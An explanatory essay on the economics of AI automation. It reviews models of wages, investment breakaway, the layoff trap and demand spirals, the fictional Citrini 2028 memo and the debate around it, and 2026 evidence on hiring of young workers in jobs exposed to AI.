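Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models wages in such an economy. He assumes that computers, given enough compute, can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls some work, such as work in food, energy and logistics, a bottleneck because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary because the economy can grow without more of it.

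Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because if only people did some of it, their fixed number would hold back everything else. Once they do, compute and human labour add to output separately, whereas before each made the other more productive. Output then grows as fast as compute and does not explode.

Wages settle at or below the cost of the compute that could do the same job. If the compute needed to replicate an hour of an electrician's work costs 30 dollars, no employer has a reason to pay an electrician more than that for the hour. Restrepo finds that wages would on average still be higher than before such AI existed, but they would stop rising with the economy. Suppose total wages went from 60 to 90 while national income went from 100 to 1,000. Workers would earn 50 percent more, but their share of income would drop from 60 percent to 9 percent and keep falling towards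 zero as the economy grew.

This average can hide losses. If the compute needed to copy one skill falls faster than the compute needed for other work, the wage for that skill falls. The model also has no unemployment, because Restrepo assumes competitive markets that put all available labour to its most productive use.

By Restrepo's figures, the end state is some way off. He gives the capacity of all the world's computers as about 10²¹ operations per second, and that of a human brain as 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If all computing grew that fast, it would match the capacity of those brains in roughly nine to thirteen years, but chip factories and budgets may not sustain the pace that long. Restrepo, who has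 sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, treats the growth of compute as given.

### Automation that finances itself

Compute requires investment, and part of today's investment comes from wages, for example through pension contributions. If machines replace workers, this source shrinks, so fast automation could use up its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation would no longer need investment from wages.

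Their answer turns on artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that work as people do but that someone can build, own and accumulate like capital. The income from artificial labour goes to its owners, who save part of it. Automation reaches what the two economists call breakaway when:

*savings from capital income* + *savings from artificial-labour income* ≥ *cost of upkeep* + *cost of the next advance in automation*

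Breakaway can happen while people still do much of the work, and an economy in which machines do nearly everything might still need savings from wages to keep going.

Edhan and Hellman prove that an advance in automation can strengthen the owners' side of this sum even if it lowers total output. In a hypothetical example that fits their equations, owners of capital and artificial labour save 40 percent of their income.

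| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 29.4 |
| Income from artificial labour | 20 | 30 |
| Workers' income | 50 | 38.6 |
| Savings from capital and artificial labour | 20 | 23.8 |
| Investment needed | 22 | 23 |

Before the advance, owners' savings fall short by 2, and workers' savings fill the gap. Afterwards, owners can pay for everything themselves, even though the economy is slightly smaller, because income has shifted to them from workers. Workers have lost 23 percent of their income.

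This case is possible in the model but less likely in practice. Output falls when firms spread scarce artificial labour over tasks that people would do better, and a profit-seeking firm has little reason to do that. Edhan and Hellman take the pace of automation as given, so something outside the model, perhaps a subsidy or a race for market share, would have to push firms to automate that far.

In a less extreme case, output rises while workers' income falls. More artificial labour always increases its owners' savings, but it lowers workers' income only if firms can replace people easily enough. If capital earns a third of national income, the elasticity of substitution between people and artificial labour must exceed 3, meaning that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of artificial labour makes firms cut their use of people, relative to machines, by more than 3 percent. If the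 elasticity is below 3, adding machines raises workers' total income, and the economy can still approach breakaway.

Workers' total income can also fall even if pay does not fall in the jobs that remain. A job survives if people still have to do at least one of its core tasks. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of all tasks and each job has ten core tasks, drawn at random from all tasks. About 65 percent of jobs still need a person. When machines can do 99 percent of tasks, only about 10 percent of jobs do. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink towards zero because few jobs are left, while the people in those jobs earn as much as before or more.

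Breakaway need not last. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating one more percentage point of tasks rises as fewer tasks remain, and is five times as high at 90 percent automation as at 50 percent. Each further step in automation has to generate enough new savings to cover that cost. Investors who expect wages to shrink may also start reducing their reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having.

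Edhan and Hellman do not estimate anything from data, so their paper cannot show how near any country is to breakaway. They also group savings by type of income, not by person. Savings from a retired bus driver's dividends count as savings from capital, so breakaway would not by itself mean that a few people own everything.

### Spending, revenue and productivity in 2026

The link from compute to capability is the best measured part of the loop. The September calibration's figure of seven index points per tripling comes from data on training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this relationship has held across many orders of magnitude. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

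The link from capability to revenue is also visible, at least for AI developers, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic's has grown faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from 6 billion dollars in 2024 to more than 20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near 70 billion.

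These figures allow a rough check on the illustrative threshold of 0.31. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their product grows 13.5-fold. With a response of 0.8 to both, capability grows about eightfold. If revenue triples in the same year, the implied output response is about 0.53, above the threshold. This estimate is probably too high because it attributes all the growth in sales to better models, including growth from marketing and from customers who had simply not tried AI before.

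Revenue pays for only part of the spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for 2026, up 77 percent from 410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Some of that serves ordinary cloud customers, but the total is about ten times OpenAI's reported annualised revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors finance most of what the AI laboratories spend. For now, better models lead to more chips mainly because investors expect future income. Spending in such a loop can far exceed sales, and it can stop quickly if expectations change.

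Circular financing makes this harder to judge. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 billion dollars in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports 10 billion in sales and the developer has a larger data centre, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The chip maker has in effect given up only what the chips cost to make, in return for a stake in the developer. Such deals can be sound, since car makers also lend money to their customers. But if the developer fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment. The Korea Times column reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has committed 105 billion dollars to AI infrastructure in Ohio, so it now helps to fund the boom that drives its chip sales.

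Local opposition has been a smaller obstacle so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026, and 85 billion dollars' worth over three years.

The link from AI capability to the output of the whole economy is the one nobody has yet clearly observed. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

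In software, some of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and reaching users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Other steps, such as deciding what to build and testing it, limited releases, and even finished software needs people who want it.

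In the survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect from AI so far, the average firm expected AI to raise its output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would be about 90 times as large after three years. Under the illustrative threshold, output would have to triple over that time for the loop to sustain itself through the wider economy. The executives may be too pessimistic, and AI may spread slowly and then quickly, but the growth they expect is far below that threshold.

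GDP figures can overstate or understate AI's benefits. Building data centres counts as output in the year it happens, so a construction boom can lift growth before AI has made any other firm more productive. GDP also misses much of what people gain from cheap or free services. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied benefits well above what the AI companies earn, but the companies cannot use that value to buy chips unless they find a way to charge for it.

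## Layoffs that reduce consumer spending

In the third loop, one firm's layoffs reduce the sales of other firms, which then lay off staff of their own. Something similar happens in ordinary recessions, when people who lose their jobs stop eating out and restaurants let waiters go. In the AI version, however, firms that lose sales also have a cheaper way to do the work, so they may not rehire when sales recover.

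### A memo from 2028

The version that reached the widest audience was fiction. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) online on 22 February. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028 and is best known by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The writers call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wanted to explore the possibility that AI works as well as its supporters hope and damages the economy for that reason.

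In the memo's scenario, companies start cutting office staff in 2026, and at first profits and share prices rise. Then the laid-off workers spend less, and companies that sell to them cut more staff to protect their margins. One company cuts its yearly spending on employees from 100 million dollars to 70 million and raises its spending on AI from 5 million to 20 million. The slump does not slow spending on AI in the scenario, because AI budgets grow even as total costs shrink. A software firm that charges per user loses 15 percent of its licences when its clients cut 15 percent of their staff, so it cuts its own staff too and spends the savings on AI.

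By June 2028 in this story, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Lenders are also hurt. Software companies default on loans made on the assumption that their customers would keep renewing, and people with excellent credit struggle to pay mortgages they took out when they earned much more.

The story depends largely on who loses their jobs. The writers say the top tenth of US earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own figures. They attribute about 75 percent of discretionary spending to white-collar workers, so if 2 percent of those workers stopped such spending, the total would fall by about 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from job losses concentrated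 among the best paid, or from people who kept their jobs but spent less because they were worried. The memo includes both effects, but the writers do not show how they reach 3 to 4 percent.

### The reaction

The S&P 500 fell about 1 percent on the Monday after the memo was published. The newsletter post *Working Memory* linked the memo to that fall and to heavy share-price losses at IBM, Mastercard and Uber. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, instead traced IBM's fall to an Anthropic announcement about COBOL, an old programming language. But he thought the memo had set off panic selling of shares in the companies it named, since analysts of Visa and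 Mastercard must already have considered AI.

Paul Krugman (2026), in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, called the memo "beautifully written" but said he did not know whether it had moved the market. He recalled that when the economist Robert Shiller asked investors why they had sold in the crash of 1987, the only consistent answer was that prices were falling. Krugman did not discuss the memo's economics there.

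Frank Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities with figures on current conditions. Unemployment was 4.28 percent, job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, and AI investment had reached about 650 billion dollars, or 2 percent of US GDP. He added that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead. The figures he cited are all compatible with a downturn that begins in late 2026.

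Flight also expected AI investment to push prices up in the near term, which bears more directly on the mechanism because prices rise when there is too much spending for the goods available. Citadel Securities' *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026) supports this with a 44 percent rise since January 2025 in a basket of AI-related commodities, excluding silver, and a 660 percent rise in the price of memory chips.

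Smith's main criticism was that the memo has no explicit model, so readers can't see which assumptions make the economy crash. He could think of two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom could lead to a crash, but considered both unlikely. Two papers from March 2026 provide explicit models.

### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would keep cutting staff even if they could all see that they were destroying their own market. A firm keeps everything it saves by automating a task but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in consumer spending.

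In the paper's example, where all amounts are fractions of the wage a task used to pay, AI does the task for 0.30, so the firm saves 0.70. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage with income from a new job or benefits, and so loses 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so the sector loses 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 in sales. This loss comes through a lower price for all firms, so each of *N* equal firms bears 0.35/*N* of it. With five firms, the one that automates loses 0.07 and its four rivals together lose 0.28.

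What stops firms from automating everything is the cost of fitting AI into the work, which rises with each further task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent it with a friction parameter. If it equals the wage, integrating the task at the halfway mark costs half a wage, and integrating the last task costs a full one. Each firm stops where the next task no longer pays:

*share automated* = (*saving* − *lost sales* / *number of firms*) / *friction*

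With five firms, that is 0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63, or 63 percent. A single owner of all the firms would count the whole 0.35 and stop at 35 percent. The table shows the results for other numbers of firms, and what owners and workers end up with.

| Firms in the sector | Tasks automated | Rise in profits, as share of old wage bill | Workers' income, as share of old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
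| Two | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Five | 63% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With very many firms, competition wipes out the entire gain to owners, and workers lose half their income. Here, each firm ignores a larger part of the damage when it has more competitors, although economists usually expect competition to protect customers from firms. Foreseeing this outcome does not help firms avoid it, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do.

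That independence also distinguishes the model from the Citrini story, because when sales fall, a firm in the model does not automate more than it already planned to. The paper describes a collective mistake that firms make once, so it supports the claim that firms may cut too many jobs but not the claim that job cuts lead to more job cuts.

### Taxes, basic income and promises

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies for the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group. The results below apply their formulas to the five-firm case, with illustrative settings for three of the remedies.

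| Measure | Firms automate | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers own half of each firm | 61% | 35% |
| Benefits or retraining replace 65% of lost income | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% (members) | 35% |
| Tax of 0.28 of the wage per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not it automates, so automating one more task is as profitable as before. A 20 percent tax on profits leaves the firm with 80 percent of whatever it earns, so the automation rate that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. Both measures can still help people who lose their jobs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend basic income as a complement to an automation tax.

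Replacing more of the lost income halves the gap between actual automation and the joint optimum by raising the optimum. Firms automate slightly more, but automation does less harm because displaced workers can still spend. If retraining led people to better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, firms would automate too little instead of too much.

Voluntary agreements fail because each firm can profit by breaking them. Suppose all five firms agree to let AI do no more than 35 percent of their work, which raises each one's profit by 6.1 percent of its old wage bill. If one firm secretly goes to 63 percent, it gains 10 percent and the other four gain 4.2 percent each. If all five cheat, each gains 2.2 percent. Firms also can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI is doing.

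The tax works because it charges each firm for the damage it does to its rivals, which is 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28 of the wage, or 14,000 dollars a year for a job that pays 50,000 dollars. Whether owners also gain depends on where the money goes. If the government returns it to the firms in equal amounts, each gets the full 6.1 percent. If the money leaves the sector, profits fall below their level before automation by 3.7 percent of the wage bill, and owners would be better off without the tax.

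A government would also need to measure automation inside each firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and procurement records could give a usable estimate. They warn that firms might move automated work abroad to avoid the tax, and suggest border charges like those some countries use for carbon.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spent half their profits there, as workers do with their wages, five firms would automate 58 percent of tasks instead of 63 percent. The gap shrinks but doesn't close, because integration costs offset most of the saving on the last tasks, leaving owners little extra profit to spend. The model treats those costs and the fees for the AI as money that leaves the sector, although in an actual economy they are income for engineers, chip makers and electricity companies.

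This makes the boundary of the "sector" important. Few industries sell half their output to their own employees. If workers spent only 5 percent of their income in the sector, five firms would automate 69 percent against an optimum of 66.5 percent, leaving little to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single sector understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is right, but a sector wide enough to include all those sales also includes the owners and the AI suppliers, whose spending then also counts.

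The basic model holds wages fixed, but economists usually expect falling wages to slow automation by making workers cheaper to keep. If wages fell by a fifth, five firms would automate about 44 percent of their work, compared with 63 percent at fixed wages. Workers' total income would still fall to 55 percent of its old level, almost the same as with fixed wages, because the pay cuts would roughly offset the income saved by fewer layoffs.

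The basic model also fixes each firm's output. In an extension, AI produces more per task than a person does, so each firm has a further reason to automate, to win customers from the others. Because all the firms expand together, none gains market share, and the gap widens. But total output rises and prices fall in proportion, so customers get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure misses this gain because it counts money, not goods. The basic model has the same problem. Output never falls in it, because prices drop until customers buy everything, so workers' incomes buy more of the sector's goods than it would appear from the money figures.

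The journalist Josh Barro made the equivalent point about the Citrini memo. In the memo's scenario, two married nurses who keep their jobs also get cheaper insurance and better deals on holidays, whereas in a conventional recession they would mostly just worry. These savings leave them more to spend on other things, which works against the spiral but does little for people who lost their jobs selling insurance.

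Very cheap AI weakens the trap as well. If integration cost a third of what the example assumes, five competing firms would automate everything, and so would a single owner of all five. Owners would have no reason to regret the outcome or support a tax. Workers' income would fall to 30 percent of its old level, which is a serious distribution problem, but the firms would not be harming themselves by mistake.

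The largest omission is any response from a government or central bank. If one of them replaced lost spending as fast as automation removed it, one firm's layoffs would not reduce its rivals' sales. The joint optimum would then rise to 70 percent, and competing firms would choose that level too. A fixed basic income does not have this effect because it does not grow as more people lose their jobs.

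### Whether the cuts feed on themselves

The second model, from Chen (2026), *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds a step missing from the first by assuming that disappointing sales push firms to automate faster. The creation of new tasks for people works against this effect. In the model, labour's share of income can hold up, settle at a lower level, or collapse to zero in a finite time. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how quickly new tasks appear. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast.

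The paper's mathematics does not support the collapse. In the equation Chen uses to find the tipping point, the demand feedback pulls labour's share back towards its resting level after a shock, but a collapse would require it to push the share further away. Chen also measures pressure on firms as the gap between their expected and actual sales, so a fall in sales that everyone saw coming would create no pressure, and the loop would stop.

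A fall in spending grows without limit only if each dollar of lost sales cuts the next round of spending by at least a dollar. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn, and owners spend 40 cents of each dollar of profit on consumption and investment. If sales fall by one dollar and firms cut wages in proportion to labour's share of US GDP (56 percent in 2024, according to Citrini Research), wages fall by 56 cents and profits by 44. Spending in the next round then falls by (0.90 × 0.56) + (0.40 × 0.44), or about 0.68 dollars, which is a loop gain of 0.68. The total loss of sales therefore levels off at about three times the first loss, even with no benefits, tax cuts or lower interest rates to soften it.

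The gain would exceed one only if firms cut wages by more than $1.20 for every dollar of sales they lost. Profits would have to rise while sales fell, and owners would have to leave most of the extra profit unspent. Firms might manage this for a year or two, since a slump gives managers a chance to make cuts they had put off, but they can make each cut only once.

### What owners do with the money

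Whether AI layoffs reduce total spending depends on how much of the former wages the new recipients spend. The company in the Citrini memo cut its wage bill by 30 million dollars. Half of that went to AI suppliers, and the other half stayed with the company or its customers. If the employees had received the money and spent 90 cents of each dollar, they would have spent 27 million dollars.

| What the recipients do with the 30 million | Their spending | Change in total spending |
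|---|---|---|
| Consume 12 million and hoard the rest | 12 million | −15 million |
| Consume 12 million and invest 15 million | 27 million | none |
| Consume 12 million and invest 18 million | 30 million | +3 million |

The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, and includes the joke that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. But every dollar of output is somebody's income. Output from a cluster of AI chips provides income to the cluster's owner, its builders and the power company that supplies it, all of whom buy things. The money can fail to circulate only if the people who receive it do not spend or lend it.

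Saving alone isn't hoarding in this sense, because a bank can lend the money to someone else to pay for a house or factory. When savings pile up, interest rates tend to fall until more people want to borrow. Spending drops when that process breaks down because rates are already near zero, lenders fear losses, or firms see no customers and don't want to build at any rate. The financial crisis in the memo matters because frightened lenders could turn the case in the table's third row into the one in its first.

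Early in 2026 the economy looked more like the third row. Investment of 2 percent of GDP and soaring chip prices suggest rapid spending. But much of the money comes from outside investors, and it did not come from wages saved by replacing workers with AI, so it is little evidence of how owners would later use such savings.

*Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column from Sanders's Senate office, poses the popular version of the question: where will demand come from when most people can't afford the products? It could come from owners and from firms that buy from one another. If owners' savings pay for ever more machines, as Edhan and Hellman describe, total spending can keep growing while workers get poorer, so a country could avoid a slump and still have most of the hardship that people fear from one.

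### Interest rates and telling signs

A central bank that saw spending collapse would cut interest rates. Smith writes in a subtitle that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". In Citrini Research's memo, however, rate cuts can calm financial markets, but an AI agent still does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month.

That is a good reason to doubt that rate cuts would bring back the manager's job. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would support spending, because low rates can still finance houses and power stations. A government can also send people money. In the memo, the policy response fails because politicians argue about two bills while the crisis grows, so the scenario depends as much on slow government as on rapid progress in AI.

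MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* quotes Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, as saying that unemployment could rise in an AI productivity boom while growth stayed strong, and that the Fed might then be unable to reduce unemployment without more inflation. This is nearly the opposite of the spiral, though people sometimes cite it as support. In Cook's scenario, there is plenty of spending but too few jobs that suit the people looking for them. In the spiral, spending is too low, and a central bank can increase it with less risk of inflation.

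The two cases would look different in the data. In Cook's case, unemployment rises while consumer spending, profits and prices hold up. In the spiral, unemployment would rise while consumer spending and inflation fell, and owners and firms would save more without investing more. Neither a falling labour share nor Chen's version of Ghost GDP, which is output growth minus total wage growth, would show which case was happening. If output grows by 4 percent and total wages by 1 percent, his measure is 3 points, even if owners spend every dollar they receive.

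The signs would also appear at different times. Chen expects firms to stop hiring before they lay people off or cut pay, so job advertisements should fall before unemployment claims rise. In the Citrini memo, US job openings are below 5.5 million in October 2026, nearly a year before unemployment claims surge. The memo's well-paid workers live on savings for two or three quarters after losing their jobs, which would further delay the fall in spending.

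Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas look for profits that fall during mass layoffs, because cheaper production should normally raise them. They suggest checking customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many rivals are adopting the same tools at once. They say layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which this pattern would appear. An ordinary recession can also shrink profits and jobs together, so comparing firms in the same industry would reveal more. If firms that lose sales for unrelated reasons, such as a failed product or a lost contract, then automate more than their rivals, weak sales do drive automation. If they don't, that step of the feedback loop is missing.

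## Evidence from jobs, wages and labour's share of income

If AI were quickly moving work from people to machines, hiring would fall before layoffs rose or pay weakened, as Chen expects. Employment would then shrink in the occupations where AI performs best, starting with young people, because they depend more on new hiring than older workers, who already have jobs. Hours and labour's share of income would fall later, and consumer spending would probably fall last.

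A recession can produce much the same sequence, so economists try to isolate AI's effect by comparing groups that a recession should affect about equally, such as people of the same age in jobs that AI can and cannot do, or similar firms that do and do not use AI.

### How economists score exposure to AI

Payroll records do not show whether AI has taken over part of someone's work, so most researchers give each occupation an exposure score. The best-known score comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who began with a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. People and GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts in full if the model could save that much time by itself, and as half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, including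 three that count in full and four that count as half, scores 0.5. Economists usually sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

Other scores measure actual use. Anthropic matches conversations with its Claude models to the same list of tasks. It also separates conversations in which people hand a task over to the model from those in which they work on it with the model.

Both kinds of score also reflect differences unrelated to AI, because exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs held by graduates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates. Anything else that hit office workers after 2022, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, can therefore look like an effect of AI. Researchers can hold education constant, but if AI mainly replaces knowledge that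 people learn at college, this removes part of the effect they want to measure.

Scores also go out of date, so ratings based on what a chatbot could do in 2023 are a poor guide to systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The economist Jed Kolko told Good Morning America that the jobs considered at risk will change as the technology does, and called the research so far "collectively inconclusive".

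### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose about 4 percent. They see no sign of widespread job losses.

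Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, the same measure was 15 percent. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from hiring. Separations (departures for any reason) fell at least as much among young people in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed, so firms were not pushing them out. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the pay data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

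Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly work with it. This is the best evidence in the paper that AI caused the decline, since higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

Five other exposure scores also gave falls of 10 to 13 percent for young people in the most exposed fifth. The result depends much more on which other features of an occupation the economists hold constant than on the choice of score. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths, using firms present since 2018. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

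| Held constant | Gap, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Exposed jobs were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to other jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the gap kept widening for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level.

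The effect is much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points in the survey, with a range that includes zero, and 13 points in the ADP data. Both sources show a gap above 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did well in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weighted the 2024 survey, which may explain some of the difference. The decline in white-collar business services looks real, but the 19 percent figure may not apply to the whole country.

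The 19 percent gap can overstate the share of these jobs that disappeared, because people can move between the groups. If someone who would have become a junior programmer becomes a care worker instead, the exposed group shrinks by one and the comparison group grows by one, so the gap counts the move twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9 percent. Employment in exposed jobs was only about 9 percent lower than if it had fallen at that same rate.

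### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home explains most of the decline in junior hiring that others attribute to AI. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, a difference of two standard deviations, roughly the gap between a lightly and a heavily exposed occupation, was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. The same difference in suitability for remote work, considered alone, was associated with a similar fall. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

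The usual explanation is that new employees learn by sitting near experienced ones, so a junior who will work from home is worth less to a firm. The timing also fits. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) also linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote jobs and found that AI did not explain it.

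Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling junior share of hires in the ADP data. Lambert and Schindler had instead used online job advertisements and professional profiles. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Neither team has shown that its result holds for the whole economy.

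The effects of remote work and AI may be impossible to separate cleanly. Jobs that people can do from home mostly produce text, code and files, which are also what language models handle best. Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could then take over. If so, part of the effect of remote work is an early stage of the effect of AI.

### Unemployment among graduates

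The payroll records don't count people without jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They used data from June, July and August 2026 because unemployment among recent graduates is especially high in summer and they thought 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use at work to have a visible effect.

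Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 percent for the summers since 2022. The rate did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed raised the 2026 rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate was not significantly higher than in earlier summers either. Fairlie and Wu compared occupations and found some link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

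This contradicts the payroll evidence less directly than it seems to. A graduate who cannot find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed in the survey but does not appear in the payroll data for analysts. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), about 42 percent of recent US graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, which usually means that they worked in jobs that do not require a degree. The unemployment rate depends on how many people are looking for work as well as on how many jobs there are.

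The comparison with young people who have no degree has a further weakness, because AI may have affected them too. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), which also uses the Current Population Survey, found that in exposed occupations the numbers of workers under 30 and of non-graduates fell while the number of graduates rose. The payroll data show a partly similar pattern. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Clerks and receptionists, for example, are exposed to AI and often have no degree. If AI reduces non-graduates' job prospects too, comparing graduates with them will hide some of its effect on graduates. The same problem weakens the argument in EPI's *Class of 2026* that AI is unlikely to be the cause because unemployment has risen for both groups. It does not affect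 Fairlie and Wu's comparison with older graduates.

Dominski and Lee also found that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point, and that real hourly pay rose by about 3 percent for graduates and for workers aged 30 to 49. When an occupation loses its beginners, average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If an office employs three people at 45 dollars an hour and one at 25, and the junior leaves, average pay goes from 40 to 45 dollars. Separating workers by age or education, as Dominski and Lee did, reduces this distortion but does not remove it.

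The broader US labour market was calm in mid-2026. The New York Fed put June unemployment at 5.7 percent for graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1 percent for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Employ America dates the decline in recent graduates' employment, relative to other workers, to the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed, and notes that only 3.7 percent of US firms reported using AI in September 2023. In the autumn, the typical employer surveyed expected to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring it expected to hire 5.6 percent more.

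### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

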